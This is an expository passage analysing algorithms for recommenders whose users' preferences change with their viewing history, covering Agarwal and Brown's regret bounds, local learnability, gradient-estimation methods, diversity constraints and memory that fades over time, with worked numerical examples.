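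If the recommender always shows item 1 with A and C, the user can settle into choosing item 1 60% of the time and each film 20% of the time. A and C then each have a fifth of memory and are not linked, so item 1 scores 0.6, which is what a 60% share requires. Showing item 1 with A and B instead gives it only a third of choices, because those films are linked. To maximise its reward, the recommender has to find the largest group of unlinked films. That is easy with four films, but 100 films have about 10^30 possible groups. (The value of λ stated in the proof doesn't give the formula that the proof goes on to use. The argument works with λ = 1/(k + 1) and menus of at least four.)

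An efficient algorithm with low regret against self-sustaining distributions would probably provide a way to solve difficult network problems. One could simulate the user, run the algorithm on the simulation, and see what it settles on. Agarwal and Brown therefore take the result as strong evidence that any benchmark much larger than the always-realizable set needs extra assumptions about preferences. But their proof covers only the worst case, and nothing suggests that real tastes encode such problems. The result is a reason to look for realistic assumptions that make the problem easier, rather than settle for the small benchmark.

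Brown and colleagues took this approach in 2024. They require only that the recommender can move the user's memory a short distance in any direction from any memory vector inside the chosen set. The recommender can then reach a good distribution in steps, even if it couldn't produce that distribution from where it started. Regret against such a set grows only as √T, but the bound gets worse as the user's memory updates more slowly. The bound therefore doesn't cover a user who weights all past choices equally, because after 10,000 choices, one more changes each item's share by at most 0.01 percentage points. This approach works only if old choices lose weight over time, and the same is true of the 2023 paper's algorithm for competing with nearly every item distribution.

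## What must be assumed to learn changing preferences from clicks?

A recommender needs the user's scores to produce a particular item distribution, because each item's menu time depends on those scores. It can estimate them only from the user's choices, which reveal only the ratios between scores, because the user would choose the same way if every score doubled. The estimates also apply only to the user's current memory vector.

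Agarwal and Brown assume in both papers that the recommender has the exact value of this vector. It therefore needs a record of every choice that affects the user, and the weight that old choices carry. The assumption fails, for example, when a viewer watches half of their horror films on another service.

### Moving the memory takes real choices

Suppose a user has made 1,000 choices, 600 of them of item 1. To find out how this user would choose if item 1 made up only 30% of their memory, the recommender needs at least 1,000 more choices, all of other items, to bring the total to 2,000. Getting back to 60% takes another 1,500 choices, all of item 1. Each cycle from 60% to 30% and back multiplies the length of the history by 3.5, so after five cycles the user has made about 525,000 choices.

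In 2022, Agarwal and Brown turned this observation into a lower bound. They give the recommender powers that no real one has: it can force the user to choose any item, and it can read every score at the current memory vector without error. Suppose its learning method needs the scores at each memory vector on some list. Let drop(v, w) be the largest fall in any item's share between v and w. Even if the recommender visits the list in the best possible order, v_1, v_2, and so on, it needs at least

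(1 + drop(v_1, v_2)) × (1 + drop(v_2, v_3)) × …

rounds, with one factor for each move.

For each move, the proof tracks the item whose share falls furthest, from a to b. If the move starts after t choices, the user's past choices of this item stay in the record, so the total has to grow to at least t × a/b. The ratio a/b equals 1 + (a − b)/b, which is at least 1 + (a − b) because b is at most 1. The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the bound holds. Multiplying the factors for all the moves gives the result.

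Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 items and the learning method needs 50 histories. In each history, a different item has half of the choices and the other 999 items split the rest evenly. Moving from one history to the next takes an item from 50% of the choices to 0.05%, which makes the history at least 999 times as long. The shortest possible first history has 1,998 choices, so the total is at least about 2 million by the second history, 2 billion by the third and 2 × 10^150 by the fiftieth.

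### Learning everything from one neighbourhood

A recommender could avoid these moves if measurements near one memory vector revealed the scores at all the others. Agarwal and Brown call a class of preference models h-locally learnable if there is a memory vector v* and a procedure that works as follows for every model in the class and every radius r, however small:

- The procedure receives estimates of the scores at h memory vectors, all within distance r of v*. Each score is divided by the sum of all the scores, and each estimate is accurate to within some β.
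- It returns a model whose scores, divided in the same way, are within ε of the truth at every memory vector.

The neighbourhood must also lie inside the always-realizable set of every model in the class, so that the recommender can reach it before knowing which model is right. Agarwal and Brown use the small area they guarantee around an even split. For 100 items and menus of five, this area extends 0.04 percentage points either side of 1%.

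They prove that four classes have this property, though the last needs a minimum radius. The counts in the table follow from the constructions in their proofs.

| Class | What an item's score depends on | Behaviour it can describe | Histories to visit for 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate polynomials | The item's own share | Growing liking, boredom, or one followed by the other | 4 for degree 2 |
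| Multilinear polynomials | Products of different items' shares | Items that reinforce or displace each other | 24,553 for degree 2 |
| Normalised multivariate polynomials | Any products and powers of shares, if all scores add up to a constant | The same, plus boredom, with one item's gain always another's loss | 5,050 for degree 2 |
| Sparse Fourier functions | A few waves in the item's own share | Liking that rises and falls repeatedly | About 100 per wave, times logarithmic factors |

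The recommender can learn univariate polynomials from so few histories because it can test many items at once. It divides the catalogue into three groups, raises the shares in one group slightly, lowers them in another and leaves the third unchanged. The third group gives a common scale for comparing measurements from different histories. By rotating the groups through these roles, the recommender can learn polynomials of even degree d from 3d/2 + 1 histories, regardless of the number of items.

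Interactions between items take many more histories to learn. A multilinear score such as 0.2 + 3v_1v_2, for some third item, is highest when the user has split their past choices between items 1 and 2. This can represent a rabbit hole in which two kinds of video together lead to another. To detect it, the recommender has to vary items 1 and 2 together, and do the same for every other pair. The number of histories needed grows roughly as n^d for both multivariate classes.

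Agarwal and Brown suggest that sparse Fourier functions suit people who go through phases. But the waves run over the item's share of memory rather than over time, so a phase ends only when that share changes. Learning these functions also requires a range of shares wide enough to tell the waves apart. In the example with 100 items, the guaranteed range is 0.0008 wide. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, two waves are then distinguishable only if their frequencies differ by at least 1/0.0008 = 1,250. A score made up of a constant and one wave would have to rise and fall over a thousand times as the share goes from 0 to 1, which seems implausible for a person's preferences.

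### How small errors become large ones

With ten items and menus of two, Agarwal and Brown's guarantee covers shares within 1.1 percentage points of 10%. Suppose one item's true score is 0.4 + 2v − 2v², where v is its share of memory. The user warms to the item until it makes up half of their choices, then tires of it. For simplicity, suppose also that the recommender can compare the item with another whose score it knows. It finds scores of 0.5638, 0.5800 and 0.5958 at shares of 9%, 10% and 11%.

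Only one quadratic curve passes through these three points, so in principle they determine the score at every share. At a share of 50%, the standard interpolation formula gives

780 × 0.5638 − 1,599 × 0.5800 + 820 × 0.5958 = 0.9,

which is correct. But if the middle estimate had been 0.581, the formula would have given about −0.7, which isn't even a possible score. If all three estimates are off by 0.001 in the worst directions, the prediction is off by 3.2.

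The magnification grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial. The table assumes evenly spaced measurements between 9% and 11% and a prediction for a share of 50%.

| Degree | Histories measured | Largest factor by which errors grow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 |
| 2 | 3 | 3,199 |
| 3 | 4 | about 288,000 |
| 4 | 5 | about 27 million |

When a choice is close to fifty-fifty, its observed frequency after N showings has a standard error of about 0.5/√N. If scores were as easy to measure as these frequencies, predicting the score at 50% with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 2 million showings at each history using a straight line, and about 10 billion using a quadratic. A person who makes 100 choices a day would make 3.65 million in a century.

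None of this affects how Agarwal and Brown's regret bound grows with T, because the magnification is a constant once the number of items and the degree are fixed. It does affect how large T must be before the bound means anything. Their algorithm also has to use a smaller neighbourhood when it visits more histories, since each visit then makes up a smaller part of the user's memory, and a smaller neighbourhood magnifies errors more. (For normalised polynomials, the printed bound has the radius the wrong way up, as if a smaller neighbourhood made learning easier. The proof implies the opposite.)

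### Users with a threshold

Suppose one user always gives an item a score of 0.3. Another gives it 0.3 until the item makes up 40% of the user's memory, then raises the score linearly to 0.9. The two users behave identically when memory is split almost evenly among the items, so even perfect measurements there can't distinguish them. This problem doesn't arise if scores are polynomials in the item's share of memory, because a polynomial that is constant over any interval is constant everywhere.

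ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, can represent both users. They compute functions made of linear pieces joined at kinks, and a kink outside the neighbourhood doesn't affect the function's values inside it. ReLU networks therefore aren't locally learnable.

Agarwal and Brown consider local learnability essentially necessary for efficient learning, but their lower bound doesn't fully establish this. The bound is exponential only if the method needs many histories that are far apart. To look for a kink in one item's score, a recommender could raise that item's share from 10% to 50% once, which makes the history 1.8 times as long. That is a large increase, but not an exponential one. The history grows exponentially when dozens of items may each have a kink and the recommender has to raise every one of them to a high share.

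### Do balanced histories predict extreme ones?

Extrapolation makes sense if a single steady process changes preferences, so that each extra horror film has a similar effect whether horror makes up 1% of someone's viewing or 60%, but much less sense if boredom or fascination sets in only after heavy exposure. The curve also has to belong exactly to the assumed class. If a user's true score departs from a quadratic by 0.001 near an even split, the prediction can be as far off as a measurement error of 0.001 would make it, and more data won't correct it.

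A platform could instead compare many users who already have different histories. Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) did this with MovieLens film ratings in *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past*. They treated each rated film as a choice between two genres. They assumed only that the same curve relates a genre's share of past choices to the chance of choosing it next for all users, and that this chance never falls as the share rises. They had data from 76,094 users for the comparison of comedy and romance.

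| Past share of comedies | Estimated probability that the next film is a comedy |
|---|---|
| 16% | 0.235 |
| 33% | 0.467 |
| 49% | 0.583 |
| 67% | 0.691 |
| 83% | 0.773 |

The curve flattens as the share rises. A straight line through the estimates at shares of 33% and 49% would predict 0.34 at 16% and 0.82 at 83%, which is too high by about 11 and 5 percentage points. These errors are moderate, but the two shares used to draw the line are 16 points apart, far more than the 2 points in the interpolation example.

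The curve may also reveal little about how any one person changes. Suppose half of the users always choose comedies 80% of the time and the other half always choose them 20% of the time. A user's past share of comedies would still predict their next choice, because it shows which kind of user they are. Sadhukhan and colleagues assume that users are alike, so they attribute all such differences to history. Their other assumption rules out boredom.

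An experiment with comics suggests that people differ even in the direction of the effect. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked 78 people to read the same 50 comics from five series and rate each from 1 to 9. Forty people read the series in rotation, so each series soon made up about a fifth of their memory. The other 38 read the series in blocks of ten comics, so their histories were much more lopsided along the way. Three of the five series averaged 0.29 to 0.57 points higher in rotation. But people who read comics every day rated all five series higher in blocks, while less frequent readers rated all five higher in rotation, by up to 1.5 points.

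These subgroups had only 16 to 23 people each, so a few generous raters could explain part of the difference. If the difference is real, a recommender can't infer from the average user whether a very uneven history will make a particular person more or less interested. Neither study tested the assumption directly. A direct test would measure someone's preferences near an even split, use them to predict that person's choices after a very uneven history, and check the prediction.

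### Measuring again instead of extrapolating

In 2023, Agarwal and Brown themselves described their earlier condition as "somewhat strong" and replaced it with a much weaker one. They still require every score to be at least λ, but beyond that they require only smoothness, in the sense that a small change in memory can't cause a large change in any score. Formally, each score is Lipschitz: for some constant L and any two memory vectors v and w,

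|f_i(v) − f_i(w)| ≤ L × Σ_j |v_j − w_j|.

With L = 1, for example, moving 1% of memory from one item to another changes the sum by 0.02, so each score changes by at most 0.02. The condition allows the user with a threshold at 40%, because the slope of that user's score changes there but the score itself doesn't jump. It rules out a user whose interest drops abruptly when an item passes some share of memory.

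Smoothness guarantees only that measured scores stay nearly right while the user's memory vector stays close to its value at the time of measurement. The recommender therefore measures the scores, uses them for a while, and measures them again once the memory vector has drifted too far. To measure the scores, it shows a series of menus that all include item 1 and together cover the catalogue, repeating each menu many times. How often the user picks an item, relative to item 1, gives the ratio of the two items' scores.

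If a total error of 0.02 in each score is acceptable, the recommender can allow 0.01 for measurement and 0.01 for drift. With L = 1, it must then measure again once the changes in the shares add up to 0.01. That takes at least 50 more choices after the first 10,000 and at least 5,000 more after the first million, so measurements stay valid for longer as the user's history grows.

With this method, regret grows as about T^(3/4), as it does with local learning when users weight all past choices equally. The method also avoids the huge magnification of errors, but it still needs a very long history. With ten items and menus of two, the recommender needs nine menus to compare every item with item 1. At 2,500 showings per menu, enough for a standard error of about 0.01 in a fifty-fifty choice, one round of measurement takes 22,500 choices, which also change the user's memory. To be sure that this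 change stays within the allowance for drift, the recommender would have to wait until the user had made about 4.5 million choices, which takes more than 120 years at 100 a day. In practice, a platform would have to combine data from many users and so assume that they resemble one another in some way, an assumption the theory for a single user doesn't need.

The 2024 framework of Brown and colleagues needs different information when the recommender doesn't know how the user's memory will respond. The recommender must start with an action, here a mix of menus, that keeps the memory roughly where it is. The effect of an action must also be approximately linear at any given memory vector, so that the recommender can learn it from small variations. Mixing menus fits the linearity condition well because it averages their choice distributions. The first condition is harder to meet, because finding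 a mix that holds the memory in place normally requires some knowledge of the scores.

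## How can a recommender learn while keeping consumption varied?

Agarwal and Brown's 2022 algorithm first ignores rewards and measures the user's preferences while keeping their history close to an even split. It then uses the remaining rounds to raise the reward, aiming only for item distributions that meet the diversity constraint. The algorithm needs λ to be at least k²/n, which is 0.4 for menus of two drawn from ten video categories.

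### Learning near an even split

The recommender starts by padding the history, which means showing in every round the k items the user has chosen least often so far, with ties broken at random. Suppose k is 2 and the user has chosen comedy twice, horror and news three times each, and the other seven categories more often. The menu then contains comedy and either horror or news. If the user picks comedy, all three are tied, and the next menu contains any two of them. An unpopular category stays on the menu until it catches up, which it eventually does because every score is at least λ. Agarwal and Brown prove that an item trails the most-chosen one by at most about five choices on average, however long the padding lasts.

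The algorithm assumes a user with no history. If a user's past choices all came from one of the ten categories, balancing the categories would take nine new choices for every past one.

The recommender then steers the user's history to several mixes close to the even split. The number depends on the learning method; it is four, for example, if each score is a quadratic function of the item's own share. Suppose the user has made 10,000 evenly split choices and the next mix on the list is 10.1% comedy. To reach that share over the next 10,000 rounds, the user must choose comedy 1,020 times and each other category about 998 times. The recommender again shows the two categories furthest behind their targets.

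At each of these histories, the recommender measures the scores by repeatedly showing menus that contain item 1, as in the 2023 method. If comedy is item 1 and the user picks horror over it 60% of the time, horror's score is 1.5 times comedy's. The recommender then returns to the even split before visiting the next history. Since all the histories on the list are close together, every move can take the same number of rounds, and the history doesn't grow exponentially.

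Finally, the recommender uses these measurements to fit a model of the scores at every memory vector. This is possible only if the user's preferences are locally learnable.

### Estimating a direction from one reward

In the earning stage, the recommender has a target distribution and tries to improve it in small steps. The natural method is gradient ascent, which moves the target in the direction in which reward rises fastest. But bandit feedback doesn't give that direction, because the recommender observes only the reward of the one item the user chose.

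*Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) solved this problem with random perturbations. The paper's example is a company that sets its advertising budget for several channels each week and sees only its total profit. Computer scientists call the method FKM.

Suppose there are only two categories, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.5. If the first category's share is x, the expected reward is 0.5 + 0.3x, so the slope is 0.3. To estimate this slope, the recommender flips a coin and aims for a share of either x + δ or x − δ. It then divides the reward it receives by δ and makes the result negative if it aimed lower. With x = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the average result is 0.68/0.1 = 6.8 after aiming higher and −0.62/0.1 = −6.2 after aiming lower. These average to 0.3, which is the slope.

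For more categories, the estimate is

(d/δ) × reward × u,

where u is a random direction of length 1 and d is the number of shares that can vary freely, one fewer than the number of items.

These estimates are right on average but very noisy. In the example, each one has a magnitude of 5 or 8, while the true slope is 0.3. With δ = 0.01, the magnitudes would be 50 or 80. The recommender therefore has to take small steps so that the noise averages out over many rounds.

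Each round of the earning stage has four steps:

1. The recommender perturbs its current target by δ in a random direction.
2. It uses the fitted scores at the user's present memory vector to find a mix of menus that produces the perturbed distribution, and draws one menu from the mix.
3. The user picks an item, and the recommender uses the reward to estimate the gradient and moves its target a little in that direction.
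4. The memory vector changes, which may rule out some distributions. If the new target is no longer allowed, the recommender replaces it with the nearest distribution that is.

The replacement in step 4 is called projection. If the first of two categories is allowed a share between 30% and 70% and a step ends at 75%, the recommender sets the share to 70%. If the upper limit later falls to 60%, it lowers the share to 60%.

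### Why a shrinking set can replace the always-realizable set

FKM requires the set of allowed points in advance, which here would mean working out which distributions are realizable at every possible memory vector. For ten categories, even a grid with steps of one percentage point has about 4.3 trillion memory vectors.

Agarwal and Brown avoid this calculation by considering only the memory vectors that the user reaches during the earning stage. The allowed set starts as all distributions that meet the diversity constraint. After each choice, the recommender removes any distribution that no mix of menus could produce at the new memory vector. The set can only shrink, and some mix of menus can produce every remaining distribution at the current vector, so the recommender can produce whichever one it targets next.

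Apart from small errors in the fitted model, the set also keeps every distribution in the benchmark. These distributions are always realizable, meaning realizable at every memory vector, so they pass every test. The regret proof requires only this, because projecting onto a convex set can't move the target further from any point inside that set. The proof would still work if the recommender dropped the earlier restrictions and projected onto the distributions that are realizable now.

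The allowed set is usually larger than the benchmark, so the recommender may do better than the theorem promises. In the earlier four-video example, the always-realizable set limits video 1 to a third of choices only because of what would happen after a history of nothing but video 1. A recommender that starts from an even history never reaches that point, and could keep video 1 at about 57%. (Four videos are too few for the theorem's condition on λ, but the same thing can happen with more.)

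### A margin for perturbations and model error

The recommender can't aim right at the edge of the allowed set, because a perturbation could push the target outside. The fitted scores are also slightly wrong, so the user's choices will differ from the intended distribution by an amount that the proof limits to ε. The scores must be much more accurate than ε, since the items on one menu may have only a small part of the total score. Agarwal and Brown calculate that errors can grow by a factor of n/(λk) between the scores and the choices. This factor is 12.5 for ten categories, menus of two and λ = 0.4.

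The algorithm deals with both problems by shrinking the allowed set towards the even split. Let r be a distance such that every distribution within r of the even split is allowed. The recommender multiplies all distances from the even split by 1 − (δ + ε)/r. For example, if the even split gives each category 10% of choices and δ + ε is a fifth of r, a category's maximum share falls from 30% to 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%. Agarwal and Brown call this method Robust Contracting FKM.

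Keeping a margin from the edge of the allowed set reduces reward because the best allowed distribution is usually on that edge. The perturbations don't reduce reward on average, since a distribution's expected reward is a weighted average of the items' rewards and opposite perturbations cancel out.

### How varied is the user's history?

The guarantee on variety covers the whole history, including the learning stage. With probability at least 1 minus a constant times T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, the user's item distribution is within a total variation distance of order ε from one that meets the constraint. Ignoring constants, the chance of failure is at most about 3% for a million rounds and 1% for 100 million.

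The consumption history is nearly even after the learning stage, and in every later round the recommender aims for a distribution that meets the entropy constraint. Averaging such distributions can't bring the entropy below the required level, so only chance can cause a violation. When the number of rounds T is large, the history will usually meet the constraint exactly if the required entropy is clearly below the maximum. With 100 million rounds, the learning stage contributes on the order of a million nearly even choices, while chance shifts the totals by only about 10,000.

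A constraint on the whole history alone would allow long one-sided periods. A user who chose only comedy in the first half and only horror in the second would still have an entropy of log 2. The algorithm prevents such periods in the earning stage because each round's target is varied. Its least varied periods come during measurement, when the user may see the same two categories thousands of times in a row.

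The method works with an entropy constraint or any other convex constraint that allows all distributions within some small distance of the even split. One example is a rule that each of ten categories must get at least 5% of choices.

### Where T^(3/4) comes from

Measuring a choice probability to within ε takes about 1/ε² showings, which also change the user's memory. To keep that change to a fraction ε, the recommender needs a history about 1/ε times as long as the measurement, or about 1/ε³ rounds. It may receive no reward in these rounds. Afterwards, the remaining errors reduce reward by about ε per round, or εT in total.

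The table shows the two costs for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

| Error ε | Learning rounds, 1/ε³ | Later loss, εT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| 0.032 | 31,000 | 32,000 | 63,000 |
| 0.02 | 125,000 | 20,000 | 145,000 |

The costs are equal when 1/ε³ = εT, which gives ε = T^(−1/4), or about 0.032 here. Each is then T^(3/4).

The optimiser's regret also grows at this rate. Its noisy gradient estimates add about n√T/δ to the regret, and the margin for perturbations adds about δT/r. If δ is of order T^(−1/4), both terms grow as T^(3/4). Agarwal and Brown's regret bound is therefore of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

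This calculation doesn't fit one of their four preference classes, multilinear polynomials, in which items can reinforce or displace each other. Their own learning result for this class requires measurements accurate to about ε², not ε, so learning takes about 1/ε⁶ rounds. Balancing this against εT gives regret of T^(6/7). The 2023 paper's method of repeated measurement restores T^(3/4) because it requires only smooth preferences.

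### How many choices does the guarantee require?

A regret bound is informative only if it is below T, since no recommender can lose more than T over T rounds when rewards are between 0 and 1. The leading term in the theorem is n × T^(3/4), which is below T only when T is greater than n⁴. With ten categories, T must exceed 10,000 rounds, or 100 days for someone who makes 100 choices a day. With 100 items, it must exceed 100 million rounds, or about 2,700 years at the same rate.

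Beyond that point, the bound still improves slowly. The bound on average loss per round, n × T^(3/4) divided by T, falls to 0.1 only when T is 10,000 times larger, which means 100 million rounds for ten categories.

The number of rounds actually required is even higher. The theorem uses perturbations of size r × T^(−1/4), but its leading term is calculated for perturbations of size T^(−1/4). Smaller perturbations make the gradient estimates noisier, so the term should also depend on r. With the best choice of δ, the threshold is then about (n/r)² rounds instead of n⁴. The proof uses r = (k − 1)/(n(n − 1)), which gives about 810,000 rounds for ten categories with menus of two, and 61 billion for 100 items with menus of five. A sharper analysis could allow a larger r, but r can't be much more than 1/n because shares can't be negative, so the threshold for this method can't fall much below n⁴.

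None of these figures includes the constants in the learning stage. With ten categories, menus of two, λ = 0.4 and scores that change no faster than memory does (L = 1), the proof's formula requires about 15 billion rounds of padding, even if we accept a measurement error of 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure and assume that extrapolation doesn't magnify errors. That is probably far more than needed. If items trail the most-chosen item by only about five choices on average, 10,000 rounds should bring most shares within a small fraction of a percentage point of 10%. A simulation could show how quickly the algorithm learns in practice, but Agarwal and Brown report no experiments.

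The theorem therefore suits a few broad categories better than a catalogue of individual videos, but the condition λ ≥ k²/n sets a minimum number of categories. With menus of five and λ = 0.5, the minimum is 50, for which n⁴ is 6.25 million rounds, or about 170 years at 100 choices a day. Smaller menus need fewer categories, but many real platforms show dozens of options at once.

### Is a better rate possible?

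Agarwal and Brown left the optimal regret rate open, and it still seems to be unknown for users who weight all past choices equally. Regret can't grow more slowly than √T, because users with fixed tastes are a special case of the model. If two categories differ in average reward by about 1/√T, the recommender needs on the order of T rounds to tell which is better, and it loses about 1/√T in many of those rounds. For 100 million rounds, √T is 10,000 and T^(3/4) is a million, a factor of 100 apart.

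When the set of allowed actions is fixed and known, algorithms can achieve √T regret, up to logarithmic factors. *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that efficient algorithms already do so for linear rewards. Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with d^(3/2)√n Regret*, proved the same rate for the wider class of convex losses. Their method estimates both the slope and the curvature of the losses. They note that bounds for early gradient-estimate methods such as FKM grow faster than √T. Neither result applies directly to a recommender whose allowed set depends on what the user has already chosen.

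A better optimiser alone would not be enough to slow the growth of the regret bound. In 2023, Agarwal and Brown replaced FKM with a less noisy method whose own regret can grow as √T if the scores are accurate enough, but their total bound still grew as T^(3/4), now with an explicit factor of (n/λ)^(3/2). For ten categories with λ = 0.4 and L = 1, that bound falls below T only after about 240 million rounds, even ignoring its logarithmic factors.

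The remaining obstacle is the regret that comes from learning the preferences. Brown and colleagues proved that in their more general framework, adversarial errors in carrying out the recommender's plan can add regret in proportion to their total size. The εT term is therefore hard to avoid if model errors take the worst possible form. Learning might be faster, however. If measurements didn't disturb the user's memory, they would take only about 1/ε² rounds, and balancing this against εT as before would give regret of T^(2/3). Reducing regret further would probably require the recommender to keep learning from users' choices while earning rewards, instead of setting rounds aside for measurement.

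## What changes when people forget old choices?

In Agarwal and Brown's 2022 model, a video that someone watched ten years ago influences them as much as one they watched this morning. In 2023, Agarwal and Brown let old choices fade. Each new choice multiplies the weight of every earlier one by a discount γ, so item i's share of memory is

v_i = (Σ γ^a over past choices of item i) / (Σ γ^a over all past choices),

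where a is the number of choices the user has made since. With a long history, this amounts to replacing v with γv + (1 − γ)e_i after each choice of item i. Setting γ = 1 brings back equal weights.

The memory horizon, m = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many recent choices still matter. If γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 choices, and a choice made 100 rounds ago counts 37% as much as the latest one. The last 100 choices make up 63% of memory, and the last 300 make up 95%.

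### Easy to move or easy to measure

Forgetting makes preferences much easier to move. If all past choices count equally, moving an item from 60% of memory to 30% and back makes the history 3.5 times as long, so the next cycle takes 3.5 times as many choices. If past choices lose 1% of their weight with each new choice (γ = 0.99), the item's share takes 69 choices to fall and 56 to recover, so every cycle takes 125.

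But a memory that changes quickly is hard to measure. Estimating a fifty-fifty choice with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 showings of the same menu. If the memory horizon is 100 choices, those showings replace the user's memory many times over, and the estimate mixes choices made in many different states. If the horizon is a million choices, they replace only 0.25% of memory, but reducing an item's share of memory from 60% to 30% takes about 693,000 choices, or 19 years at 100 a day.

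Agarwal and Brown express this trade-off by setting the horizon m to T^c, where T is the number of rounds and c is between 0 and 1. For a million rounds, c = 1/2 means a horizon of 1,000 choices, and c = 3/4 means about 32,000. Running a recommender for longer doesn't lengthen a real person's memory, so it helps to read their bounds with m in place of T^c.

### Measuring over and over

The recommender can still compete with the always-realizable set for long horizons if scores change smoothly with memory and λ is at least k/n. It measures the scores repeatedly, as in the equal-weights case, but with a fixed horizon the measurements no longer become less frequent as the history grows.

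Measuring to within ε takes about 1/ε² showings, and the result stays good for about εm choices, because that many choices replace a fraction ε of memory. The recommender therefore spends a fraction 1/(ε³m) of its time measuring and loses about ε per round the rest of the time. The two losses are equal when ε = m^(−1/4), so regret is of order T/m^(1/4), which is T^(1−c/4) when m = T^c. At c = 1 this matches the T^(3/4) regret of the equal-weights case.

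If a person's horizon is fixed at m choices, the bound on average loss per round is m^(−1/4), ignoring constants, however long the recommender runs. That is 0.1 for a horizon of 10,000 choices and 0.32 for a horizon of 100. With the constants included, the horizon in the earlier example of ten categories, and not just the number of rounds, must exceed 240 million choices before the bound rules out losing everything. The bound is this weak partly because the algorithm discards its old score estimates. The preference model never changes, so a recommender that reused those estimates whenever the memory returned to a similar state could probably do better.

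### The deferred bandit gradient

Between measurements, the recommender has to improve its target distribution using the reward of one chosen item at a time. Agarwal and Brown's new method, the deferred bandit gradient, relies on the randomness already present in the user's choices instead of the noisy random perturbations used in the 2022 algorithm.

Suppose the target gives an item a 5% share, the user picks it, and the reward is 0.8. The method credits that item with 0.8/0.05 = 16 and all other items with zero. As in Exp3, dividing by the probability makes the credits right on average. A credit of 16 is still a wild estimate of a reward that can't exceed 1, so the method pays it out in equal instalments over n/ε rounds. With ten items and ε = 0.1, that means 0.16 per round for 100 rounds. In each round, the target moves in the direction of the instalments due, then back to the nearest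 distribution that the scores allow. The method also keeps every share at or above ε/n, so no instalment can be larger than 1. (The printed algorithm divides each credit by n/ε twice, but the proof divides only once.)

Instalments reduce noise but make the algorithm act on outdated rewards. If rewards switch from one item to another, the target keeps moving towards the first item for a while. The proof accounts for this delay in the benchmark's reward but not in the algorithm's. With Agarwal and Brown's step size, the omitted loss grows at most as T^(1/2+c/4), which never exceeds T^(1−c/4), so their rate for changing preferences still holds. However, the √T rate they give for perfectly known scores doesn't follow from the proof.

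### When familiarity breeds liking

The always-realizable set can be small because it must allow for every possible history. If old choices fade, the recommender can lead the user out of a bad state. It then needs some assurance that there is a path, and Agarwal and Brown get this from a condition on preferences. They call preferences scale-bounded if, for some σ ≥ 1, every score satisfies

(1/σ) × [λ + (1 − λ)v_i] ≤ f_i(v) ≤ σ × [λ + (1 − λ)v_i].

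The expression in brackets is a straight line that rises from λ, for an item with no share of memory, to 1, for an item with all of it. With σ = 1.2, a score can be up to 20% above this line or 17% below it. (The lowest possible score is now λ/σ.)

In one example, there are ten items, each menu holds two, λ = 0.01 and σ = 1, so scores lie exactly on the line. If the user has never chosen item 1 and has chosen the other nine equally often, item 1 scores 0.01 and each of the others scores 0.12. Even if item 1 appears on every menu, it gets only 7.7% of choices. Any distribution over ten items gives at least one item 10% or more, and that item could be the one the user has never chosen, so the always-realizable set is empty.

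Yet the recommender can make item 1 dominate this user's choices. Starting from an even history, it puts item 1 on every menu next to the item with the smallest share of memory. The user picks item 1 half the time at first, which raises its score, so they pick it more often. Its share of memory passes 90% after about three memory horizons, or about 300 choices when γ = 0.99. If the recommender keeps item 1 on every menu, the share settles near 99%. The recommender can instead hold the share at 90% by showing item 1 in 92% of rounds.

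The matching benchmark is the smoothed simplex, which contains every distribution after mixing it with a little of the even split:

(1 − φ)x + φ × (1/n, …, 1/n), for any distribution x.

Agarwal and Brown's guarantee uses φ = 4kλσ², which is 0.08 for this user. The benchmark then includes giving one item 92.8% of choices and each of the others 0.8%. As λ approaches zero, the smoothed simplex grows to include nearly every distribution, because the even split has to make up only a small part of the mixture. The always-realizable set, in contrast, is empty unless λ is high.

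### How the recommender moves and measures at once

Agarwal and Brown proved that if σ is at most √(n/(2k)), then from any memory vector in the smoothed simplex, the recommender can use some mix of menus to produce any distribution in that set within a distance λφ of the vector. In the example, the guaranteed distance is only 0.0008. But the recommender can repeat such moves, and because the user forgets old choices, their memory shifts toward the new ones.

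The recommender can also measure scores without moving the memory much. It chooses menus that, by its present estimates, should make the user's choices match their current memory. If it intends an item to get 10% of choices and the item gets 12%, the item's true score is 1.2 times the estimate, relative to the others. At the start, the recommender knows only the band of scores that σ allows. It assumes the lowest allowed score for items below an even share and the highest for items above it. If an item falls below an even share, the recommender therefore shows it often enough to catch up, which keeps the memory near the even split while the measurements accumulate.

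Once the scores are good enough, the recommender works in batches somewhat longer than the memory horizon. In each batch, it moves the memory vector to a new target, re-measures the scores, and uses the average rewards to choose the next target.

This procedure has two main costs. About m choices in one place determine the scores to within 1/√m, and errors of that size cost T/√m in total. The recommender also gets only about T/m chances to adjust its target. Ordinary regret over that many steps is √(T/m), and each step lasts about m rounds, which makes √(Tm). With m = T^c, the sum is T^(1−c/2) + T^(1/2+c/2). For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the costs are:

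| Memory horizon | Imprecise scores, T/√m | Slow adjustment, √(Tm) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (c = 1/4) | 178,000 | 5,600 | 183,000 |
| 1,000 (c = 1/2) | 32,000 | 32,000 | 63,000 |
| 32,000 (c = 3/4) | 5,600 | 178,000 | 183,000 |

The exponents are equal when 1 − c/2 = 1/2 + c/2, which gives c = 1/2 and regret of order T^(3/4). As c approaches 1, the regret from slow adjustment approaches order T. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result, in which rewards moved to an item that a user with equal weights could no longer learn to like in time.

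The constants are again very large. The bound has a factor of n⁴L, which is 10,000 for ten categories with L = 1, so the bound falls below T only after more than 10^16 rounds. The proof also requires λ to be at least T^(−c/4) times a polynomial in n. For λ = 0.01 and c = 1/2, that condition requires at least 10^16 rounds, even without the polynomial.

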